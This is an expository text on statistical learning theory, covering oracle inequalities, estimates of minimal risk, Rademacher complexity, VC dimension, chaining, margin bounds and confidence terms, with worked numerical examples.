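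Considering many classes loosens the bound by adding the factor j(j+1) inside the logarithm. In the histogram example with n = 1,000,000, the class with 128 cells is the eighth (j = 8). With δ = 0.05 and an approximation error of 1/128, the oracle inequality limits the risk to 0.022 above the Bayes risk, with probability at least 90%. If the 128-cell class had been fixed in advance, the three-term bound would give 0.021 at the same confidence, so not knowing the right class raises the bound by about 0.001.

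Other versions have different constants. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin use an upper bound on the two-sided deviation between risk and empirical risk as the penalty, and their oracle inequality contains twice this penalty. The doubling arises for the same reason as the factor of 4 in many textbooks. They also point out that support vector machines and the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, follow the same pattern. Both minimise empirical risk plus an increasing function of the size of the coefficients.

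The penalty need not come from a complexity measure at all. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi show that any reliable estimate of the risk of each ĥ_j will do, including its average loss on m held-out examples. For losses between 0 and 1, the selected predictor's expected risk is then at most the Bayes risk plus

min_j [approximation error of H_j + E(L(ĥ_j) − L̂(ĥ_j)) + √(ln j/m)] + 1/√(2m).

The second term in the brackets is the actual average overfitting of ĥ_j, which can be far below any worst-case bound. If the learner holds out 100,000 examples, the terms that depend on m add only 0.007 for the eighth class.

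*Complexity Regularization* applies the idea to single predictors. Each h in a countable collection has a code length c(h) in bits, chosen so that the sum of 2^(−c(h)) is at most 1, and the learner minimises

L̂(h) + √((c(h)·ln 2 + ½ ln n)/(2n)).

The expected risk of the result is at most 1/√n above the minimum of the same expression with L(h) in place of L̂(h). A histogram classifier with k cells can be encoded in 2k bits, k for the number of cells and k for their labels. For k = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the penalty and the 1/√n term add up to 0.0095.

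### Estimating L* from data

A learner with an oracle inequality still does not know the value of L*. The sample contains information about L*, but much more about which low values can be ruled out than about the true value.

A lower bound follows from two facts used in the derivation: L̂(ĥ) is at most L̂(h*), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far L̂(h*) can exceed L*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

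L* ≥ L̂(ĥ) − B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

There is no complexity term, however large H is. The predictor h* must exist and not depend on the sample, but we do not need to know which predictor it is.

An upper bound based on the training error needs the complexity term. L* is at most L(ĥ), and the gap bound for ĥ gives, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

L* ≤ L̂(ĥ) + 2·Rad_n(loss class) + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

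Omitting the Rademacher complexity term can make the upper bound on the minimum risk L* false. If 1,000 classifiers predict by coin flip on 100 training examples, the lowest training error is typically about 0.34, and the confidence term is 0.12 for δ = 0.05. Adding only these two would put L* below 0.46, but L* is 0.5.

A held-out test set gives a different upper bound on L*. Every predictor in H has risk at least L*, so the test error of ĥ plus a Hoeffding allowance bounds L* from above with no explicit complexity term. Complexity still matters, because in a rich class the risk of ĥ may be far above L*, which makes the bound loose. In the corner example, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, the training error would typically be about 0.295 and the test error about 0.30. Together they place L* between 0.283 and 0.312 with probability at least 90%.

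Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning*, study this asymmetry through two error probabilities:

p₋(n, ε) = P(L* < L̂(ĥ) − ε),

p₊(n, ε) = P(L* > L̂(ĥ) + ε).

L̂(ĥ) − ε is a reliable lower bound on L* if p₋ is small, and L̂(ĥ) + ε is a reliable upper bound if p₊ is small.

Their bound on p₋ also rests on a single fixed minimiser h*, but they use Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of how large the losses of h* typically are. For losses between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

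L* ≥ L̂(ĥ) − √(2v·ln(1/δ)/n) − B·ln(1/δ)/(3n),

where v is the mean squared loss of h*. Neither the number of parameters nor the dimension of the inputs appears, which is why Wu and Yang call the bound dimension-free. Under the 0–1 loss v equals L*, so this version beats Hoeffding's when L* is below about ¼. If the minimal empirical risk is 0.05 on 10,000 examples, solving the inequality for L* gives a lower bound of 0.045, compared with 0.038 from Hoeffding. Wu and Yang describe the bounded case as an easy consequence of a classical result, and their new work on p₋ concerns unbounded losses.

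Bounding p₊ is harder, because any predictor in H might by luck have a training error below L*. Wu and Yang sort the predictors into layers by their true risk. A predictor with a risk of L* + 0.1 can bring the minimal empirical risk below L* − ε only if its training error is too low by more than 0.1 + ε, which is unlikely in a large sample. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from the layers with risk close to L*. They require a sample size of order (1 + d_B)/ε², where d_B is the *box dimension* of the class, meaning that the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the class grows roughly like r^(−d_B) as r shrinks. For a class with N parameters in a bounded set, on which the loss depends smoothly, d_B is at most N. The result contains an unspecified constant, so it shows how the sample size must scale but not how many examples are enough.

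### Detecting an inadequate class

Wu and Yang conclude from the lower bound that a modest sample can be enough to show that a class is inadequate, however many parameters it has. The required sample size n is of order (σ²/ε²)·ln(1/δ), where σ² is the variance of the loss of h*. For the 0–1 loss with ε = δ = 0.05, 600 examples are enough by Hoeffding's inequality. If the labels in the corner example were free of noise, L* would be 0.25 and the lowest training error on 600 examples would average about 0.23. The learner could then conclude with 95% confidence that no linear classifier has a risk below about 0.18.

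A high minimal empirical risk is evidence against the class, but a low one is not evidence in its favour. For the class of finite lists, L* is 1 but the minimal empirical risk is always 0, so the test never detects the high minimum risk. The same happens with any class that has a high minimum risk but is flexible enough to fit the whole sample. The lower bound is valid whatever the complexity of the class, but complexity strongly affects whether the bound is informative, which limits the test's use for the very large networks that Wu and Yang have in mind.

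The test also requires the true minimum of the empirical risk. If training stops at a poor solution, the high training error may be due to poor optimisation rather than a limitation of the class. A learner who knows that the solution's training error is within some margin of the minimum can subtract that margin from the lower bound, but such a margin is rarely known for neural networks.

A third limitation is noise. Wu and Yang state the test for targets that are exact functions of x, where the Bayes risk is zero and L* consists entirely of approximation error. They show that, under squared loss, L* in general equals the noise variance plus the smallest mean squared distance between a predictor in H and the conditional mean of y given x. A high L* may therefore mean that the class is poor or that the labels are noisy.

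Data alone cannot always show whether a high minimum risk L* comes from label noise or from approximation error. Suppose the inputs come from a grid so fine that no input appears twice in a sample. In one case, each example's label is a fresh coin flip. In the other, each grid point has a permanent label, set by a single coin flip before any sampling. Samples from the two cases look exactly alike, but the Bayes risk is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Therefore, no method can give a useful lower bound on the Bayes risk that holds for every distribution, although the same sample does give one for L*.

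## Rademacher complexity

Take a class F of real-valued functions and a fixed sample z_1, …, z_n. Flip n fair coins to get signs σ_1, …, σ_n, each +1 or −1, and find the function in F whose values on the sample line up best with the signs. The *empirical Rademacher complexity* of F is the average score of that best function,

R̂ad_n(F) = E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σ σ_i f(z_i),

where E_σ averages over the coin flips only. The *Rademacher complexity* Rad_n(F) is the average of R̂ad_n(F) over samples.

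If F consists of classifiers with outputs +1 and −1, the score of a classifier is the fraction of signs that it matches minus the fraction that it misses. A classifier that matches 60% of the signs scores 0.2. The signs contain no pattern, so a high score can only come from having many different classifiers to choose from. In terms of training error,

R̂ad_n(H) = 1 − 2 × (average lowest training error on random labels).

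A complexity of 1 means that H can reproduce every labelling of the sample.

### A case small enough to compute by hand

Let the sample be two numbers, x_1 < x_2, and let H contain the threshold classifiers, which output −1 to the left of some point and +1 to the right of it. On this sample they produce only three pairs of outputs: (−, −), (−, +) and (+, +). There are four equally likely pairs of Rademacher signs.

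| Signs | Best outputs in H | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | (+, +) | 1 |
| (−, −) | (−, −) | 1 |
| (−, +) | (−, +) | 1 |
| (+, −) | (+, +) or (−, −) | 0 |

The average score, and so the complexity, is 0.75. It would be 1 if the class could also produce (+, −), and 0.5 if the class contained only the two constant classifiers. Adding more thresholds between x_1 and x_2 doesn't change the complexity, since they all give the same outputs on the sample.

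The complexity also depends on the distribution of the inputs. If x_1 and x_2 are equal, the thresholds can produce only (−, −) and (+, +), and the complexity falls to 0.5. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, x_1 and x_2 are equal half the time, so Rad_2(H) is 0.625.

### Conventions

Definitions differ in two ways that affect the constants. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, use the definition above. Koltchinskii and Panchenko take the absolute value of the sum before the supremum, as do Bartlett and colleagues. Bartlett and Mendelson do this too, and also replace 1/n with 2/n. The table compares the definitions for the thresholds with two distinct points. Its last column gives the symmetrisation bound for the loss class, where G is the largest amount by which a risk exceeds its training error and D is the largest gap between the two in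 either direction.

| Definition | Complexity of the thresholds | Symmetrisation bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n, no absolute value | 0.75 | E G ≤ 2 × complexity |
| 1/n, absolute value | 1 | E D ≤ 2 × complexity |
| 2/n, absolute value | 2 | E D ≤ complexity |

Taking the absolute value raises the complexity from 0.75 to 1 because a classifier that gets every sign wrong then scores as well as one that gets every sign right. For example, the outputs (−, +) get both of the signs (+, −) wrong. If a class contains the zero function, the absolute value can at most double its complexity.

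In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked the theory in the proof language Lean and needed both versions of the complexity, with and without the absolute value. The two-sided deviation D requires the absolute value, but some standard tools for bounding the complexity control only the one-sided supremum. They also show that the supremum over an uncountable class has a well-defined expectation if the losses are bounded and vary continuously with the predictor's parameters, and if a countable set of parameters comes arbitrarily close to all the others (they add a mild topological condition that ordinary parameter spaces satisfy).

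Some theorems use the *worst-case* complexity, the largest value of R̂ad_n over all possible samples. It can be computed without knowing the distribution, but it can be far too pessimistic. For example, the class of all classifiers on the interval [0, 1] has a worst-case complexity of 1 for every n, but if every input is the same number, its Rademacher complexity at n = 10,000 is only 0.008.

### Finite classes

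For a finite class, the size of the class gives an upper limit. Kakade and Tewari (2008), in *Massart's Finite Class Lemma and Growth Function*, give a short proof of this result, whose usual source is Massart (2000), in *Some applications of concentration inequalities to statistics*. Write each function as the vector a = (a_1, …, a_n) of its values on the sample. If there are N vectors, none longer than r, then

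E_σ max_a (1/n) Σ σ_i a_i ≤ r·√(2 ln N)/n.

To prove it, let μ be the expected maximum of Σ σ_i a_i, without the factor 1/n. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives e^(λμ) ≤ E e^(λ·max), and the exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the N exponentials. Each of these is a product over the sample points, with factors

E e^(λσ_i a_i) = (e^(λa_i) + e^(−λa_i))/2 ≤ e^(λ²a_i²/2).

Multiplying the factors and summing over the N vectors gives e^(λμ) ≤ N·e^(λ²r²/2), so μ ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2. Setting λ = √(2 ln N)/r gives μ ≤ r·√(2 ln N).

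The outputs of a ±1 classifier form a vector of length √n, so Rad_n(H) ≤ √(2 ln N/n). For losses between 0 and B the vectors can be as long as B√n, but it pays to subtract B/2 from every loss first. This leaves the complexity unchanged and halves the maximum length. *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) uses this centring to get the sharper constant. The result is

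2·Rad_n(loss class) ≤ B·√(2 ln N/n).

For 1,000 classifiers and n = 10,000, the complexity term is at most √(2 ln 1000/10,000) ≈ 0.037. Adding the confidence term gives the earlier limit of 0.062 on the excess risk. The number of classifiers has little effect because the bound depends only on the square root of its logarithm. A million classifiers would raise the bound on the complexity term to 0.053.

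The lemma's bound is nearly exact when the classifiers are unrelated, but much too high when they are similar. If their outputs are independent coin flips, the true complexity term is about 0.032. If instead each of the 1,000 classifiers disagrees with one fixed member of the class on at most 1% of the sample points, subtracting that member's losses from all the others leaves vectors with at most 100 nonzero entries and therefore length at most 10. Applying the lemma to these vectors bounds the complexity term by 0.0074.

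### VC dimension

An infinite class of classifiers produces only finitely many labellings of a given sample, so the lemma still applies with N equal to the number of labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's m(n) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any n points. The *VC dimension* d of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points + and the right one −. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3, and linear classifiers with p features and an intercept have d = p + 1. The VC dimension can be infinite even for a class with one parameter, such as the classifiers that predict the sign of sin(θx).

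The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that m(n) ≤ (en/d)^d once n is at least d. The finite-class lemma then gives

Rad_n(H) ≤ √(2d·ln(en/d)/n).

For linear classifiers with ten features and n = 10,000, this is 0.131.

The logarithm comes from the method of proof. For thresholds on n distinct inputs there are n + 1 labellings, and counting them gives a bound of 0.043 at n = 10,000. The complexity itself equals 2/n times the expected maximum of a random walk of n steps. That maximum is about 0.8√n, so the complexity is about 1.6/√n, or 0.016. The counting bound is larger because the lemma holds even for n + 1 unrelated scores, whereas neighbouring thresholds differ on only one sample point and so have almost the same score.

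### Covering numbers and chaining

*Chaining* takes into account the distance between functions, defined as the root mean square of their difference on the sample. The *covering number* N(u) is the smallest number of functions in the class such that every function in the class lies within u of one of them.

The simplest approach is to replace every function with the nearest member of a single cover, which changes its score by at most u, and then apply the finite-class lemma to the cover's N(u) functions. For a class of VC dimension d, the resulting bound still contains a logarithm of n, because u has to be small and a smaller u requires a larger cover.

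Chaining uses many covers, at distances c/2, c/4, c/8 and so on, where c is the largest root mean square of any function in the class. It reaches each function by a sequence of steps, from its approximation in one cover to its approximation in the next. A step to the cover at distance u is at most 3u long, and there are at most N(u)² different steps of this kind. By the finite-class lemma, they contribute at most 6u·√(ln N(u)/n) to the complexity. Coarse covers have long steps but few of them, and fine covers have many steps but short ones. Adding up the contributions, and stopping at some smallest distance ε, gives Dudley's entropy integral:

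R̂ad_n(F) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du,

with the integral running from ε to c/2. Sonoda and colleagues verified the inequality with these constants in Lean, and *AI4SLT* (2026) contains a Lean proof of a more general version, for sub-Gaussian processes. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) the integral has 12/n in front of it instead of 12/√n, only because distances there are not divided by √n.

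The remaining ingredient is a limit on N(u). Two vectors of 0–1 losses that differ on a fraction q of the sample are √q apart. A theorem of Haussler implies that, for VC dimension d,

N(u) ≤ e(d + 1)·(2e/u²)^d.

According to *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014), Dudley was the first to apply chaining, a technique due to Kolmogorov, to empirical averages, and his own limit on the covering number had an extra logarithmic factor that Haussler removed. The square root of ln N(u) now grows so slowly as u shrinks that the integral stays finite all the way down to zero. It is at most a constant times √d, so

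Rad_n(H) ≤ C·√(d/n)

for a constant C that does not depend on the class, the distribution or n. *II. High Dimensional Estimation under Weak Moment Assumptions* (2020) applies this to the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, by which the observed distribution function of a sample approaches the true one everywhere at once. The largest gap between the two functions is the uniform deviation for thresholds. Counting labellings shows that it shrinks like √(ln n/n), and chaining improves this to 1/√n.

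No bound that depends only on d and n can have a better rate than √(d/n). If the distribution puts equal probability on d points that the class can label in every way, each point appears about n/d times in the sample, and the class can match the majority of the random signs at each point. The complexity is then about 0.8·√(d/n) when n is much larger than d.

Chaining improves the rate, but the constants from this argument are very large. For thresholds with n = 10,000, Haussler's limit and Dudley's integral together give a bound of about 0.17, while counting labellings gives 0.043 and the true value is 0.016. With these constants, chaining would give a smaller bound than counting only beyond 10^60 examples. Counting labellings or calculating the complexity directly is therefore a better way to get a number for a particular class of classifiers.

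Chaining is more useful for real-valued functions, which usually give infinitely many different vectors of values. The bound then depends on how fast ln N(u) grows as u shrinks. If it grows like u^(−α) with α below 2, the complexity is still of order 1/√n. If α is above 2, the best choice of ε gives a bound of order n^(−1/α). For α = 10 and a million examples, this is 0.25, ignoring constants. Bartlett and Mendelson state a similar division for another measure of richness, the fat-shattering dimension.

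### Linear predictors

Let H contain the functions h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of a weight vector w with the input x. Suppose that the weight vector has length at most W and every input has length at most R. Then, whatever the number of features,

Rad_n(H) ≤ W·R/√n.

Zhang gives a short proof in *Statistical learning via loss minimization*. The score of h is the inner product of w with the vector (1/n) Σ σ_i x_i. This is largest when w points in the same direction as that vector and has length W, so the supremum is W/n times the length of Σ σ_i x_i. The expected length is at most the square root of the expected squared length. When the squared length is expanded, each cross term has a factor σ_i σ_j with mean zero, so the expectation is the sum of the n squared input lengths, which is at most nR².

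With W = R = 1 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.01, whether the inputs have ten features or ten million. The bound is exact if the inputs are orthogonal and all have length R. If all the inputs are the same vector of length R, the complexity is still about 80% of the bound.

This is consistent with the VC bound, which depends on the number of features. The VC bound concerns the class of signs of ⟨w, x⟩. Scaling w down does not change any sign, so limiting the length of w does not restrict the classifiers. The norm bound helps only if the loss depends continuously on the value of ⟨w, x⟩.

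Kakade and colleagues derive this bound, up to constants, and others like it from a single theorem about strongly convex functions. One of the others limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights to W_1 and each feature to at most R_∞ in absolute value. With p features,

Rad_n(H) ≤ W_1·R_∞·√(2 ln(2p)/n).

For a million features and W_1 = R_∞ = 1, this bound is 0.054 at n = 10,000. The bound based on lengths would be useless here, because an input can have length 1,000, which makes W·R/√n equal to 10. Kakade and colleagues point out that covering numbers would have given a worse result for this class, with extra logarithms of n even after careful chaining.

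### From predictors to losses

The excess-risk bound uses the complexity of the loss class, while most of the results above concern the predictors. For the 0–1 loss and ±1 classifiers, the complexity term is Rad_n(H), because the loss class has half the complexity of H. In the two-point example, the losses have complexity 0.375. The halving depends on the one-sided definition. With an absolute value, the constant ½ in the loss (1 − y·h(x))/2 no longer averages out. If both labels in the example are +1, the losses then have complexity 0.75 and the thresholds have complexity 1.

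Other losses call for the *contraction inequality*. A function φ is K-Lipschitz if |φ(u) − φ(v)| ≤ K·|u − v| for all u and v, so that its slope never exceeds K. If the loss is a K-Lipschitz function of the prediction for every value of y, then

Rad_n(loss class) ≤ K·Rad_n(H).

The proof replaces the losses by K times the predictions, one example at a time. Fix all the signs except σ_1, and let A(h) be the part of the sum that comes from the other examples. Averaging over the two values of σ_1 gives

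½·sup over h and h′ of [φ(h(x_1)) − φ(h′(x_1)) + A(h) + A(h′)].

The difference between the two values of φ is at most K·|h(x_1) − h′(x_1)|. We can drop the absolute value because swapping h and h′ reverses the sign of the difference without changing A(h) + A(h′). This leaves the average over σ_1 of the same supremum, with K·h(x_1) in place of φ(h(x_1)). Repeating this for the other n − 1 examples completes the proof. Each step involves only one example, so φ may depend on that example's label.

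If Rademacher complexity is defined with an absolute value, the inequality has an extra factor of 2 and requires φ(0) = 0. Bartlett and Mendelson take that version from Ledoux and Talagrand.

Zhang applies the inequality to least-squares regression. Suppose that the weight and input vectors have length at most 1 and the targets lie between −1 and 1. Predictions then also lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error and its slope are both at most 4. Hence Rad_n(loss class) ≤ 4/√n, and at n = 10,000 the complexity term is at most 0.08. The confidence term, with B = 4 and δ = 0.05, is 0.098, so the excess risk is at most 0.18 for a loss that can be as large as 4. Zhang's general theorem, which uses the two-sided deviation, gives 0.40 for the same problem.

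### Convex hulls and voting

Many successful classifiers combine simpler ones by a weighted vote. Boosting, for example, adds classifiers one by one and gives each a weight. If the weights c_j are positive and add up to 1, the combined score f(x) = Σ c_j h_j(x) belongs to the *convex hull* of the base class H, the set of all weighted averages of its members.

Taking the convex hull leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. For fixed signs, the correlation of a weighted average with the signs is the weighted average of the members' correlations, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The hull of 1,000 base classifiers is infinite, but its complexity at n = 10,000 is still at most 0.037. The bound for weights with a limited absolute sum follows in the same way, since those predictors are, up to scaling, averages of the p features and their negatives. The invariance is standard, and *Efficient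 Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) lists it with the √(d/n) bound among the facts its proofs rely on.

The result applies to the scores, though, and the prediction is the sign of the score. Taking signs is not a Lipschitz operation, and the class of signs can be much richer than H. The standard remedy is to look at the *margin* y·f(x), which is the share of the votes for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one. Choose a margin γ in advance, and use a loss that equals 1 for margins of 0 or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at γ, and stays there. This loss is never below the 0–1 loss and is 1/γ-Lipschitz. The gap bound and the contraction inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every weighted vote f,

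risk of f ≤ (fraction of the sample with margin below γ) + (2/γ)·Rad_n(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where the risk is the probability that the vote gives the wrong label.

Suppose a vote among the 1,000 classifiers has a margin of at least 0.5 on all 10,000 training examples, so at least 75% of the voting weight is correct on each. Its risk is then at most 0.16, no matter how many of the classifiers take part in the vote. If the smallest margin were 0.2, the bound with γ = 0.2 would be 0.38. Koltchinskii and Panchenko have a factor of 4 instead of 2 in the complexity term because they use the contraction inequality with an absolute value.

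Boosting tends to produce large margins in experiments, and Koltchinskii and Panchenko regard margin bounds as a partial explanation of why it predicts well. They also improved the bound by using more information about the class than its Rademacher complexity. For a vote with no training errors, a smallest margin γ and a base class of VC dimension 2, their bound is of order (nγ)^(−2/3), compared with 1/(γ√n) for the older one. At n = 10,000 and γ = 0.2, these are 0.006 and 0.05, ignoring constants. The theory does not supply a usable constant, but a constant of 1 worked well in their experiments with AdaBoost, a boosting method.

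### Gaussian complexity and maximum discrepancy

*Gaussian complexity* replaces the random signs with independent standard normal numbers. It is never smaller than about 0.8 times the Rademacher complexity, and Bartlett and Mendelson quote a result that it is larger by at most a factor of order ln n. It is larger, for example, when the class consists of a function for each of n sample points that is 1 at that point and 0 elsewhere, along with the negatives of these functions. The best score with random signs is then always 1/n. With normal numbers, it is 1/n times their largest absolute value, and this largest value averages about 4 for n = 10,000.

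Bartlett and Mendelson use Gaussian complexity because normal variables have comparison theorems that random signs lack. They use one of these theorems, Slepian's lemma, to show that if a fixed logical rule combines the outputs of k classifiers, the complexity of the combined class is at most twice the sum of the complexities of the k original classes. Their bounds for decision trees build on this result.

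The *maximum discrepancy* is the largest difference, over all functions in the class, between a function's averages on two halves of the sample, and it uses no random signs. For the 0–1 loss, a learner can compute it by flipping the labels in one half and running ERM on the modified sample. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that, for functions with values between −1 and 1, the expected maximum discrepancy lies between Rad − 2√(2/n) and 2·Rad + 4√(2/n), where Rad is the Rademacher complexity defined with a factor of 1/n and an absolute value.

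### The reverse inequality

The lower bound on the uniform deviation that Bartlett and colleagues give has a counterpart for the one-sided definition of Rademacher complexity. Let G⁻ be the largest amount by which a training error in H exceeds its risk, the mirror image of G. Then

Rad_n(loss class) ≤ E G + E G⁻ + B/(2√n).

The proof uses symmetrisation in reverse. We write each loss as its deviation from the risk, ℓ_h(z_i) − L(h), plus the risk L(h). The risks contribute at most B/(2√n), because they lie between 0 and B and multiply the average of the n signs, whose positive part has a mean of at most 1/(2√n). In the deviations, we replace L(h) by the loss on a ghost example, which can only increase the expected supremum. The signs now multiply differences between two independent losses from the same distribution, so removing them does not change the expected supremum. The result is the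 expected largest difference between the average losses on two samples, which is at most G⁻ + G because, in expectation, one average exceeds the risk by at most G⁻ and the other falls below it by at most G.

Since G and G⁻ are both at most the two-sided deviation D, it follows that

E D ≥ ½·Rad_n(loss class) − B/(4√n).

For 1,000 classifiers that guess independently at random, with n = 10,000, Rad_n(loss class) is about 0.016. The inequality guarantees an expected deviation of at least 0.0056, and the true value is about 0.017. The correction of order 1/√n is necessary because D can be 0 when the complexity is positive. This happens when the class contains only two predictors, one with a loss of 0 on every example and the other with a loss of 1. Every training error then equals the risk, but the complexity is about 0.4/√n. Bartlett and colleagues conclude from their version of the inequality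 that, for bounded losses, the uniform deviation tends to zero exactly when the Rademacher complexity does.

The reverse inequality gives a lower bound on the uniform deviation but not on the excess risk of ERM, which can be far smaller. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 classifiers guess at random and one has a risk of 0.10. The guessers keep the uniform deviation at about 0.017 and the complexity term at about 0.032. But the lowest training error among them is typically about 0.484, while the good classifier's is close to 0.10. The probability that ERM picks a guesser is less than 1,000·e^(−800), so the excess risk of ERM is effectively zero.

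The three-term bound can be much larger than the expected excess risk even when there are only two classifiers. If their losses differ on a fraction q of all examples, the complexity term is about 0.8·√(q/n) for large n. When one of them has the lower risk, the probability that ERM picks the other falls exponentially with n, and so does the expected excess risk. A more precise estimate of Rad_n cannot bring the bound below order 1/√n in this case, because Rad_n itself is of that order. A sharper bound has to use the fact that ERM rarely selects a predictor whose risk is far above L*, and measure complexity only among predictors close to the best.

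## The confidence term

The confidence term, B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), allows for an unlucky sample. The expected excess risk of ERM is at most 2·Rad_n, and the excess risk exceeds 2·Rad_n by more than the confidence term with probability at most δ. With n = 10,000 and B = 1, the term is 0.024 for δ = 0.05 and 0.053 for δ = 0.000001.

For the 1,000 classifiers, the complexity term is at most 0.037 and the confidence term is 0.024, so with 95% probability the excess risk is at most 0.062 (summed before rounding). With δ = 0.000001 the bound is 0.090. Reducing δ by a factor of 50,000 therefore adds less than 0.03 to the bound.

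### Choosing δ

The learner chooses δ, as van der Laan stresses. A smaller δ gives a more cautious statement about the same predictor ĥ. One can also fix a margin t and ask how often the excess risk goes beyond it:

P(L(ĥ) − L* > 2·Rad_n + t) ≤ e^(−nt²/(2B²)).

With n = 10,000 and B = 1, this probability is at most 0.61 for t = 0.01, 0.14 for t = 0.02, 0.011 for t = 0.03 and about four in a million for t = 0.05. Doubling t raises the bound to its fourth power, so δ can be very small without a large increase in t. Keeping the confidence term at 0.024 while lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.000001 takes 4.6 times as many examples.

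Each of these statements concerns a single sample size. A learner who keeps collecting data may want a bound that holds at every sample size from some point on. Van der Laan points out that the Borel–Cantelli lemma gives this guarantee if the failure probabilities at successive sample sizes have a finite sum. Setting δ = 1/n² makes the sum finite, so with probability one the bound fails at only finitely many sample sizes. The confidence term is then 2B·√(ln n/n), or 0.061B at n = 10,000.

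### Why the size of the class does not matter

The confidence term depends on the class only through a bound on how much replacing one example can change Φ. This bound is 2B/n for a class of any size, including an infinite one. Enlarging the class from 1,000 classifiers to a million therefore raises the complexity term but leaves the confidence term at 0.024.

For a finite class, adding the two terms gives a slightly looser bound than necessary. If we instead add up the failure probabilities of the N classifiers, ln N and ln(1/δ) appear under one square root, and the bound on the excess risk is √(2 ln(2N/δ)/n). The square root of a sum is smaller than the sum of the square roots, so this method gives 0.046 for the 1,000 classifiers instead of 0.062.

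### From tails to averages and back

A bound that holds for every δ implies a bound on the expected excess risk. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of its tail probabilities, so integrating the inequality above over all positive t gives

E L(ĥ) − L* ≤ 2·Rad_n + ∫ e^(−nt²/(2B²)) dt = 2·Rad_n + B·√(π/(2n)).

For the 1,000 classifiers, integration gives a limit of 0.050, while the direct argument, which takes expectations before using McDiarmid's inequality, gives 0.037. Integration gives the higher limit because it adds the amounts by which the excess risk is above 2·Rad_n on some samples but doesn't subtract the amounts by which it is below on others.

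Knowing the bound at only one value of δ is much less useful. With δ = 0.05, the excess risk is at most 0.062 on 95% of samples but could be as large as 1 on the others, so we can conclude only that its mean is at most about 0.11.

Bounding the tail of the excess risk is harder than bounding its average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean divided by δ with probability at most δ. Applied to the excess risk, this gives L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2·Rad_n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The table compares the resulting limits on the excess risk for the 1,000 classifiers.

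| δ | Three-term bound | Markov's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.074 |
| 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 3.7 |
| 0.000001 | 0.090 | 37,000 |

Any bound above 1 is vacuous, because the loss cannot exceed 1. Markov's inequality gives such a weak bound because it uses only the mean, and a quantity with a small mean can still occasionally be large.

Some learners do behave like this. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, a method for noise-free classification, has expected risk at most d/(n + 1) for a class of VC dimension d. Manfred Warmuth conjectured that it also has the best possible high-probability bound, which is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted this by showing that for many common classes, including linear classifiers with two or more features, some versions of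 the algorithm have a high-probability bound no better than the one Markov's inequality gives, up to a constant.

Their simplest example uses the whole numbers from 1 to 2n as inputs, all equally likely and all with the correct label 0. The class contains the classifier that always outputs 0 and, for each number, a classifier that outputs 1 on that number only. Assume the sample consists of n different numbers, and call it bad if their sum leaves a certain remainder when divided by 2n + 1. On a bad sample, the algorithm outputs 1 for every number it has not seen, so its risk is 0.5. On any other sample, it always outputs 0 and has zero risk.

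We can bound this algorithm's expected risk by considering the sample and a new number together. Removing different numbers from these n + 1 leaves sums with different remainders, so at most one removal leaves a bad sample. The new number is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability of a mistake is at most 1/(n + 1). There are only 2n + 1 possible remainders, so for at least one choice of remainder, at least 1/(2n + 1) of all samples are bad. With that choice and n = 10,000, the expected risk is below 0.0001, but the risk is 0.5 with probability at least 1 in 20,001.

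Replacing one example can turn a good sample into a bad one and change this algorithm's risk from 0 to 0.5. ERM is protected against such jumps because its excess risk never exceeds Φ = G + (L̂(h*) − L*), and Φ changes only slightly when one example is replaced.

*Confidence boosting* can make a learner more reliable when only its expected risk is bounded. The method splits the sample into about ln(1/δ) parts, trains the learner on each part separately and keeps the best of the resulting classifiers. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that for the one-inclusion graph algorithm this gives a risk of order (d/n)·ln(1/δ). The logarithm multiplies the complexity here, whereas the best possible bound, like the three-term bound, adds the part that depends on δ.

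### The price of using observed complexity

Rad_n depends on the unknown distribution, but a learner can in principle compute the empirical complexity R̂ad_n from the sample. Replacing one example changes R̂ad_n by at most B/n, because the losses on that example lie between 0 and B. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Rad_n ≤ R̂ad_n + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The excess-risk bound contains Rad_n twice, so the substitution adds 2B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which equals the original confidence term. Two inequalities must now hold at once. Allotting each a failure probability of δ/2 gives

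L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 2·R̂ad_n + 2B·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term rises from 0.024 to 0.054. Applying McDiarmid's inequality just once, to the difference Φ − 2·R̂ad_n, reduces the 0.054 to 0.049. This difference has a mean of at most zero and changes by at most 4B/n when one example changes, so the confidence term is 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

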